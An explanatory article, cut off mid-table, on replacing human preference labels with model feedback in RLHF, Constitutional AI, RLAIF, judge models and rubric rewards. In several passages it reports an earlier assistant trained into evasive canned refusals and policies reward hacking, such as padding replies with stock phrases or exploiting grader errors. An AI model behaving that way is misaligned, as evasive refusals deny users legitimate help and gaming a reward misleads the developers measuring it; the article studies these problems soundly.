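# Replacing human feedback with model feedback in the training of language models

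## What does human feedback do in training, and what can a model take over?

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model given "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capital of Germany, because questions on the web often come in lists. A second phase, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant that answers. At first, people guided this phase by writing example tasks and answers and judging what the model produced.

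The best-known way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In RLHF, the score derives from human preferences. Developers have since handed much of the human part to other language models, or to the model being trained. Model feedback here means any label, score, critique or filtering decision that a model produces in place of a person. When the preference labels or scores come from a model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term dates from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using written principles.

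### The pipeline

Most later recipes are variations on one that OpenAI published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, into InstructGPT. OpenAI later used the same method, with small changes, to train ChatGPT. For InstructGPT, it hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The contractors wrote the first instructions themselves, because early customers of OpenAI's programming interface rarely phrased their requests as instructions. Customers eventually supplied most of the instructions. The contractors also wrote example answers, known as demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts.

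Imitation has limits as a training method because good answers take a long time to write and, for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, no single text is the correct one. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book. So OpenAI's contractors also ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

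In the final stage, the model in training, called the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then used the scores to update the policy in small, bounded steps. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

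No person labelled anything in that last stage, so RLHF delegated most of its grading to a model from the start. The feedback was human because people made the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### From comparisons to a reward

To get from "this answer beat that one" to a number, the reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

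Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A, exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score has meaning only in comparison with another answer's. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all pairs.

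If three out of four raters prefer A, the best-fitting score gap is about 1.1 points. The fourth rater's disagreement shrinks the gap by the same amount whether that rater was careless or has different taste.

The policy then trains on this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it responds to prompt x with answer y. E denotes the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy itself writes. The reference model π₀ is usually the policy as it stood after the demonstrations, and β is a positive number with which developers set the strength of the second term. That term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is

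KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

with the sum running over all possible answers y; the objective averages it over prompts. It is zero when policy and reference behave identically. Suppose only two answers exist and the reference model gives each of them half the probability. A policy that has moved to 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.37. Had the reference given the favoured answer only 1%, the same policy would have a divergence of 3.8. The penalty thus falls most heavily on text that the reference model would almost never have written. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so in practice the algorithm samples answers from the policy and compares the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

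*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The scores are unreliable on other kinds of text, and a policy trained to raise them will find outputs that score too high. Raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic that shows this happening. Researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model were no longer matched by gains on the other.

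Some tasks allow a more reliable reward than the score of a model trained to imitate human preferences. A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer with a reference answer, a test suite or a proof checker. Lambert traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the open Tülu 3 models of autumn 2024, and credits the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making the method popular. Reward hacking remains possible, since a program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong.

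### Which jobs a model can do

The contractors who helped train InstructGPT wrote instructions, wrote answers and compared answers. In mathematics and programming, people can also check a solution step by step or mark only the final result. A model can do each of these tasks in place of a person.

| What a person does | What enters training | What can replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Writes instructions | Tasks to practise on | A model that writes new instructions and filters out poor ones |
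| Writes answers | Text to imitate | A stronger model's answers, or the policy's own best ones |
| Compares answers | Preference labels | A judge: a language model that compares, scores or criticises outputs, sometimes against a written list of criteria (a rubric) |
| Checks reasoning steps | A score for each step | A process reward model |
| Checks final results | A verdict of right or wrong | An outcome verifier, or a majority vote among the policy's own answers |

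Models took over the first row early: Self-Instruct, for example, grew a large set of instructions from a small human-written one.

The table doesn't show where the judging model's information comes from, which differs greatly between arrangements. When a stronger model judges a weaker one, the weaker model can learn distinctions that the stronger one already draws. When a model judges itself, it gets no outside information, so any improvement has to come from its recognising good answers more reliably than it produces them. When an external signal checks the model, such as a program run, a proof check or a human label, the training loop receives information that no model in it had. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also sorts the research by the source of the signal, but into four groups. Real systems mix the arrangements. For instance, a model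 may write tests that a computer then runs, and how much outside information the results add depends on how good the tests are.

### Why developers make the switch

Cost is the most obvious reason to replace human labels with model labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, in some cases above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Human labels also take time to organise. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, which costs about half a million dollars and provides weekly deliveries for six weeks. The buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Buyers who want raters for mathematics or code have to reserve them weeks ahead. Preference labels are most useful when the compared answers come from the current model or a closely related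 one, and the model keeps changing during training. A model judge can label new answers as training produces them.

Labels from models were cheap, but for a while they were too poor to be useful. According to Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, model-made training data worked in post-training only once models of GPT-4's class arrived.

Cao and colleagues argue that as models approach and pass human ability, people struggle both to write answers worth learning from and to tell which of two answers is better, so their labels get worse as they get more expensive. This is a reason both for and against using model judges, since a person who cannot assess an answer will also have trouble assessing the judge. Methods meant to keep human supervision reliable when people cannot judge a model's work unaided are called scalable oversight.

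### How much human raters agree

The remaining reason is consistency. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group that had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures look better than they are, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every pair of answers had a truly better one and raters erred independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater picked the better answer about 84% of the time.

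How often people agree depends heavily on the task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among experts over 5,651 pairs of research reports, with more agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, three raters agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair's agreement was no better than chance. People do not reliably agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time.

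Some of this disagreement comes from how the question is asked. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed on 61.65% of pairs when asked for one overall preference, 69.00% when asked only about helpfulness, and 66.53% when asked only about safety. Better instructions can remove that part of the disagreement without using a model.

Models agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* (2025) compared raters on 300 samples and found that human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and model raters more than 90%. Agreement between a person and a model reached 90.33% in the best case. This is higher than the agreement between people, as one should expect if the model is a good judge. If human raters are right 84% of the time, a flawless judge would match any one of them on 84% of pairs, while two of them would match each other on only 73%.

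High agreement among models can also mean that they make the same mistakes. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had three people and three models score the same 300 outputs. Any two models gave the same score 57–61% of the time, and any two people 46–53%. One person matched the other two people 53% and 46% of the time but matched the models only 37–42% of the time, so the models shared a standard that differed somewhat from that person's.

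Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and model-generated data is the reverse. Combining several judgments reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share. For example, if three independent raters are each right 84% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Human data is only relatively low-bias, since Lambert also lists flattery and length among the things that sway human raters.

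### Human labels that come from models

According to a September 2026 report by the technology news site 404 Media, labels supplied as human do not always come from humans, although all these comparisons assume they do. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors hired to judge chatbot responses on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which puts the workforce on some projects above ten thousand. Two of the three said that colleagues had been fired for having a model do the work. One contractor admitted to doing this and shared what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

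Such labels are hard to catch. Contractors who review others' work may not use AI detection tools, which one document describes as unreliable, or tell a contractor what raised their suspicion. They go by repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI text and suspiciously fast work. Mercor, a company that employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

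A handful of anonymous accounts cannot establish how common this is, and dismissals include only the people who were caught. But when raters paste in a model's verdict, human labels look more like model labels, so studies that test a model judge by its agreement with people probably tend to overstate how well it matches human judgment.

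## Can a model's preferences stand in for a person's?

A contractor who secretly pastes in a chatbot's verdict is replacing human feedback with model feedback, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had already tried openly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for which answers were harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

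### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had used human raters to train its previous assistant to be harmless. The raters rewarded refusals, so the assistant became evasive and often gave canned replies to sensitive questions. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why. They also wanted to change the training target without hiring raters again, since a model can relabel a whole dataset as soon as someone rewrites a principle.

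The method has two stages. The first starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it tends to go along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model first to point out what is harmful in its answer and then to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. In its revision, the model calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers ran this cycle four times on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

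The critiques mattered less than the revisions. Many were inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models did almost as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second stage, RLAIF, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge received the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the judge's probabilities for the two options directly as the label, so 70% for (A) became a label of 0.7. These soft labels worked much better than recording only the winner. When the judge first wrote out its reasoning, known as chain of thought, it usually settled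 on one answer as it wrote, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave extreme answers, and limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

People still did much of the work. The reward model learnt harmlessness from the 182,831 comparisons labelled by the judge, but it learnt helpfulness from 135,296 comparisons labelled by people. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and about a quarter of the harmful requests.

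Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and compared their replies. They found the constitutional model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. It was also almost never evasive. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human training labels were older, from a time when workers had no such instruction and probably favoured evasion. Some of the constitutional model's lead may therefore reflect the newer instructions rather than a better labeller.

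Reward hacking appeared here too. With too much training, the model became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies.

### Turning a judge's opinion into a label

Bai and colleagues mixed human and model labels, so they could not compare the two on the same task. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison for summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained two reward models on an existing set of answer pairs, one using the original human labels and the other using labels from PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model with no special training as a judge.

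The labelling prompt begins with a description of the task and, optionally, a few worked examples, followed by the text and the two candidate answers. It ends with "Preferred Response=", so the natural next token is "1" or "2". The researchers took the model's probabilities for these two tokens and rescaled them to add up to one. In the version that worked best for summaries, they first had the model explain which summary was better, then added this explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

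Judges' preferences also depend on the order in which they see the answers, which is called position bias. Lee and colleagues corrected for it by asking about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaging the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, favouring the first position both times. The average, 0.55, becomes the label and indicates a slight preference for A. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.55 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2 points, while the first result alone would correspond to a gap of more than 0.8.

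Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results works better for some judges than others. When comparing summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The Small version did so for 21% and the Extra Small version for 56%, and both leaned towards the second position. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice for 50% of pairs. Averaging stops a judge from rewarding a position, but it leaves little information about the answers where position decided the verdict. It also doubles the number of queries. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) instead describes a method that finds the directions in a judge's internal activations that carry position and length bias, and switches them off.

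Larger judges agreed with people more often. The rate on summaries was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra Small. Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% with the 73–77% agreement among people that Stiennon and colleagues estimated for the same data. But Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, and those are probably easier. The two dialogue tasks had no such filter, and the best prompts gave agreement rates of 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

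Better prompts raised agreement by less than three points. With a short task description, having the model write out its reasoning raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Worked examples helped only on harmless dialogue, and including eight cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling several rationales and averaging the resulting preferences also lowered agreement, although Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five. The two teams used different models and test questions, so it is hard to tell which result is the exception.

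### What people thought of the trained models

The more important test is whether people like the trained policy's answers. Human raters ranked them against answers from the same model before reinforcement learning. For harmless dialogue, where many answers are equally safe, they instead marked each answer as harmless or not.

| Human verdict | Model labels (RLAIF) | Human labels (RLHF) | Baseline |
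|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% | – |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparison, raters chose the RLAIF policy over the RLHF policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, and neither result differed significantly from an even split. Both policies had learnt to write longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. For the adjusted rows, Lee and colleagues therefore estimated from the raters' choices how often each policy would win if the answers were equally long. This adjustment removed more than half of both summary policies' lead over the baseline.

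The tie is odd because the reward models trained on model labels were worse than those trained on human labels at predicting human preferences on fresh pairs (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue). Part of the difference may be an artefact, since the fresh labels came from the same source as the human training labels, and a reward model can learn the habits of a particular group of raters. But accuracy also seems to be a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. When Lee and colleagues labelled summaries with a simpler prompt, they got a more accurate reward model (77.9%) but a worse policy.

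Combining human and model labels did not improve on human labels alone. A policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, a difference small enough to be chance. One would expect a mixture to do better if the two kinds of label contained different information, though Lee and colleagues thought that other ways of mixing might still work.

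These results were important to the argument for RLAIF, but they are narrower than their influence suggests. They cover three tasks. The policies were all PaLM 2 Extra Small, and in the main experiments the judge was a much larger model of the same family. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after adjusting for length. The judges are also several generations old, so the agreement rates are mainly of historical interest. The experimental design, which uses different labels for the same pairs and has people judge the outcome, remains more useful.

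### Scoring without a reward model

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy changes during training, and retraining it on new labels takes time. Lee and colleagues tested direct RLAIF, which uses no reward model. The judge scores each new answer during training, and that score is the reward.

The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the rating the judge would most likely give, the researchers compute an average over all ten, weighted by probability:

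s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

P(i | y, x) is the probability that the judge gives rating i to answer y on prompt x. The score is the average of the ratings, weighted by these probabilities. If the judge puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the score is 7.1. Another answer with 10%, 50% and 40% on the same ratings scores 7.3. The most likely rating is 7 in both cases, so using it alone would hide the slight difference between the two answers from the policy. The score is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

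To save computing power, these experiments used PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge, the same size as the policy. Raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's preferences were first used to train a reward model. When raters compared the two methods side by side, they chose direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. In helpful dialogue, the policy trained with direct RLAIF won 66% of comparisons with the baseline. The policy started as the same model as the judge, making this an early case of a model improving through its own judgements.

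This method requires a call to the judge for every answer the policy writes, whereas the usual method uses the judge only once, to label the dataset. The extra calls are a bigger drawback when the judge is large. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) similarly uses a model's numerical scores as the reward during training.

Ratings and comparisons are not interchangeable. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same two in 60% of cases, for both people and models. A developer who switches from comparisons to ratings may therefore train a model towards a somewhat different target, even with the same judge. One later refinement gives the judge a rubric instead of a single overall scale.

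### Is it the judging that helps?

Even though model labels performed as well as human labels, a strong model might be more useful for writing the answers that another model learns to imitate. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open projects used answers from GPT-3.5 for the imitation step, then preference labels from the stronger GPT-4 for the second step. An improvement after the second step might therefore reflect only the switch to GPT-4.

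Several open models were first trained with the usual recipe. Each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts. For the rest, GPT-4 chose between an answer by GPT-3.5 and one by the model in training, and the model learnt from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The feedback clearly helped most models, in some cases raising their win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than ten percentage points. Next, the models imitated GPT-4's answers on all prompts, without any feedback. This worked as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

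The test should have favoured feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, both gave the preferences and picked the winners. But the test did not measure what people prefer.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a small simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The strong model's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. The judge's preferences are accurate, but it can only choose between answers that the student produces, and hardly any of those are as good as the strong model's. Training on the judge's choices improves the student, but not as much as training it to imitate the strong model's answers. If the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile, the judge could pick those out, and training on its choices could make the student better than the strong model.

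This doesn't undermine the tie that Lee and colleagues found, because both of their policies started from the same baseline, but it does make the gains over that baseline less impressive. Their summary baseline had learnt to imitate summaries by Reddit users, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those originals 79% of the time. Sharma and colleagues would expect feedback to help a lot when the demonstrations are this weak. Their account does less to explain the helpful-dialogue experiment in which one model was both judge and starting policy, because raters still preferred the result even though no stronger model was involved.

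Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their finding to human feedback. People find comparing answers easier than writing them, so their comparisons can contain information that their demonstrations lack. For a model, comparing can be harder than writing because it has to read two whole answers.

### Untrained judges and trained ones

Lee and colleagues used a general-purpose model without further training. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues measured how much less accurate such a judge is than a model trained on preference data. All their judges and reward models started from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the untrained judge picked the preferred answer 67.75% of the time, even with written reasoning and a majority vote over 32 attempts. Trained reward models reached 73–74%. On UltraInteract,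 which covers mathematics, code and logic, the judge scored 68.8% and the reward models about 94%. Mahan and colleagues report the gap as 9 to 36% of the judge's accuracy, which is about 6 percentage points on UltraFeedback and 25 on UltraInteract.

The reward models did so well only on data like their training data. Mahan and colleagues also tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models. After training on UltraInteract, the standard Bradley-Terry reward model did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the untrained judge got 76.6% right.

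The proposed remedy is to train a judge on preference labels, as a reward model is trained, while still having it reason in words. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict for pairs whose preferred answer is already known. It is then trained with DPO, using reasoning that led to the right verdict as positive examples and reasoning that led to the wrong one as negative examples. This hybrid scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback and 90.2% on UltraInteract. After training on UltraInteract, it scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 75.0% on the other RewardBench questions, where the untrained judge scored 78.0%. The negative examples were necessary on UltraFeedback, where a version trained only on the positive ones did no better than the untrained judge.

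One test case shows the kind of error that training corrects. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names two and the other names three. The untrained judge chose the longer answer, describing it as more detailed, while the trained judge took into account that the user had asked for two.

An 8-billion-parameter model is a weak judge by today's standards, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. The labels in UltraFeedback also come from GPT-4, so on that dataset the experiment measures how well a small model can learn to predict a larger model's preferences rather than a person's. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked the same labels against an independent reward model and found that the two often disagreed about which answer was better. Mahan and colleagues do show that an untrained judge applies its own general standard and needs examples to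 learn the standard of a particular dataset, whether that standard came from people or a model.

### Comparisons since 2025

Newer comparisons support this when the standard is unusual. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers advertising inside chatbot answers and asks judges to predict which of two versions people prefer, or whether they see a tie. A majority vote of eight untrained judges did not make up for the missing human labels. It scored 47.87 and 50.43 on the two reported measures, while a single model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, scored 50.54 and 55.76.

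Disagreement among model judges is a useful warning that their label may not match human preferences. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, used three models to compare pairs of corrected texts and trained only on pairs where all three agreed. Four people then labelled 50 of the retained pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it in 77.4% of the retained pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The filter works, but it removes the close calls, and even unanimous judges went against the human consensus more than a fifth of the time.

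*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that when three other models relabelled 2,400 legal answers, 91.7% of the preference pairs kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. The labels evidently don't depend much on which model produced them, but a check that uses only models doesn't show whether lawyers would agree with them.

Few recent studies repeat the full experiment of training models on both human and model labels and asking people to judge the results. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) comes close. Its labels come from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people compared models trained on the probe's labels with models trained on the 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dialogue data. The models trained on the original labels did better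 with DPO, but those trained on the probe's labels did better with IPO, a related training method. The study was small, with 250 pairs of answers in all, and used small models. Still, if the training method can reverse the ranking, there may be no general answer to whether human or model labels are better.

Much of the work now combines human and model labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses the case where there is a small set of human labels and a much larger set of model labels, and the model's probability of preferring one answer differs from a person's. Adding more model labels doesn't remove this difference. If people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and the model does so 45% of the time, a million extra model labels will only estimate the 45% more precisely. A modest number of human labels on similar pairs is enough to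 reveal the difference.

Practical systems try to use those human labels where they help most. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model first labels all the examples. A reward model trained on those labels then helps select the ones people should correct, and the process repeats. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a larger version of the idea, used to build a family of reward models. Human annotators verify a "gold" set under a strict protocol. Language models then label a larger "silver" set, using the human preferences as a guide. The gold set reveals the mistakes of a reward model trained on the silver set, and the next round of labelling concentrates on similar cases. In a final phase, that reward model and another trained only on human-verified data select many more examples without human checking.

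### What developers disclose

Anthropic still uses a constitution, but the version it published on January 21, 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*) replaces the list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. In its accompanying post, Anthropic writes that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for later versions, including example conversations, responses in line with its values and "rankings of possible responses". Ranking responses is the comparison step of the 2022 method. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, but not fully to some models it has built for specialised uses.

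The post does not give the number of rankings that come from Claude or the share of preference labels that still comes from people. Bai and colleagues compared their results with those of human labels in 2022, but the post makes no such comparison. Anthropic says it asked outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology to comment on the document, so people outside the company had some influence on the standard, if not on the individual labels.

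*RightDiff* (2026), which presents a reward model that explains its verdicts, used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to compare answers in preference pairs from four public datasets. For each pair, Qwen listed the differences between the answers, wrote criteria, applied them and chose a winner. *RightDiff* discarded every pair in which Qwen's choice contradicted the dataset's existing label or Qwen quoted words that did not appear in the answers, which left about 109,000 pairs. Qwen therefore supplied the reasons, but the existing labels determined which answer counted as better in the pairs that were kept. At least one of the four datasets had gone through a mixture of automatic filtering and human checking.

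## How can a model grade answers that have no single right solution?

In rubric-based training, written criteria like those in *RightDiff* determine the reward itself. This makes reinforcement learning possible for tasks such as medical advice, where many good answers exist and no program can recognise them all. A rubric's criteria usually apply to one prompt, unlike the principles in a constitution, which apply to every conversation.

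### From criteria to a reward

An expert or a language model first writes a list of criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight. The policy then answers the prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds that answer y to prompt x meets the criterion and 0 if not. Both sums run over all the criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

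Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the example of a 65-kilogram patient with severely acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate the patient should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. Suppose answer A works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why a partial correction is safer, but leaves out the calculation. Four of the rubric's seven criteria give these marks:

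| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for a full correction | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower, safer dose | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Reward | 17 in total | 5/17 = 0.29 | 9/17 = 0.53 |

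Answer A gives risky advice but still gets more than a quarter of the reward, because in a weighted sum a correct calculation partly makes up for a wrong dose.

Most of the experiments below then train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. If A and B were the only answers in the group, GRPO would make B more likely, even though B is incomplete.

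A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. Rubrics can be useful even where such a check exists, because the check covers only the final result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work on mathematics in which rubrics penalise spurious reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

### What a rubric adds to a judge's rating

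Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and a formula combined the marks. In the other, which worked better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, this second version produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

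A smaller experiment on 3,500 HealthBench prompts shows where the gain came from:

| How the policy was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

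Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by almost 8 points, about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added another 4 points and did as well as using human-written rubrics. The weights made little difference, as a version without importance labels scored 38.8% and the full rubric scored 37.2% in the same comparison.

GPT-4o-mini both trained the policies and scored them on HealthBench, so a policy that had learnt to exploit its grading mistakes would also have scored well. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more reliable, because its questions have known answers.

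### Checklists drawn from the instruction

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the idea to everyday requests. They took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and had four small models write answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used these answers to list the ways an answer could fail, then turned each one into a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. Training with these checklists produced better policies than training with checklists written from the instruction alone.

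The larger model also served as the judge. It scored each answer on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores to reduce noise. Language models are bad at questions such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, so where possible the model also wrote a short program to check. The program's result and the judge's score counted equally. The researchers kept the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differed most on some question and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO.

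| Source of the preference labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
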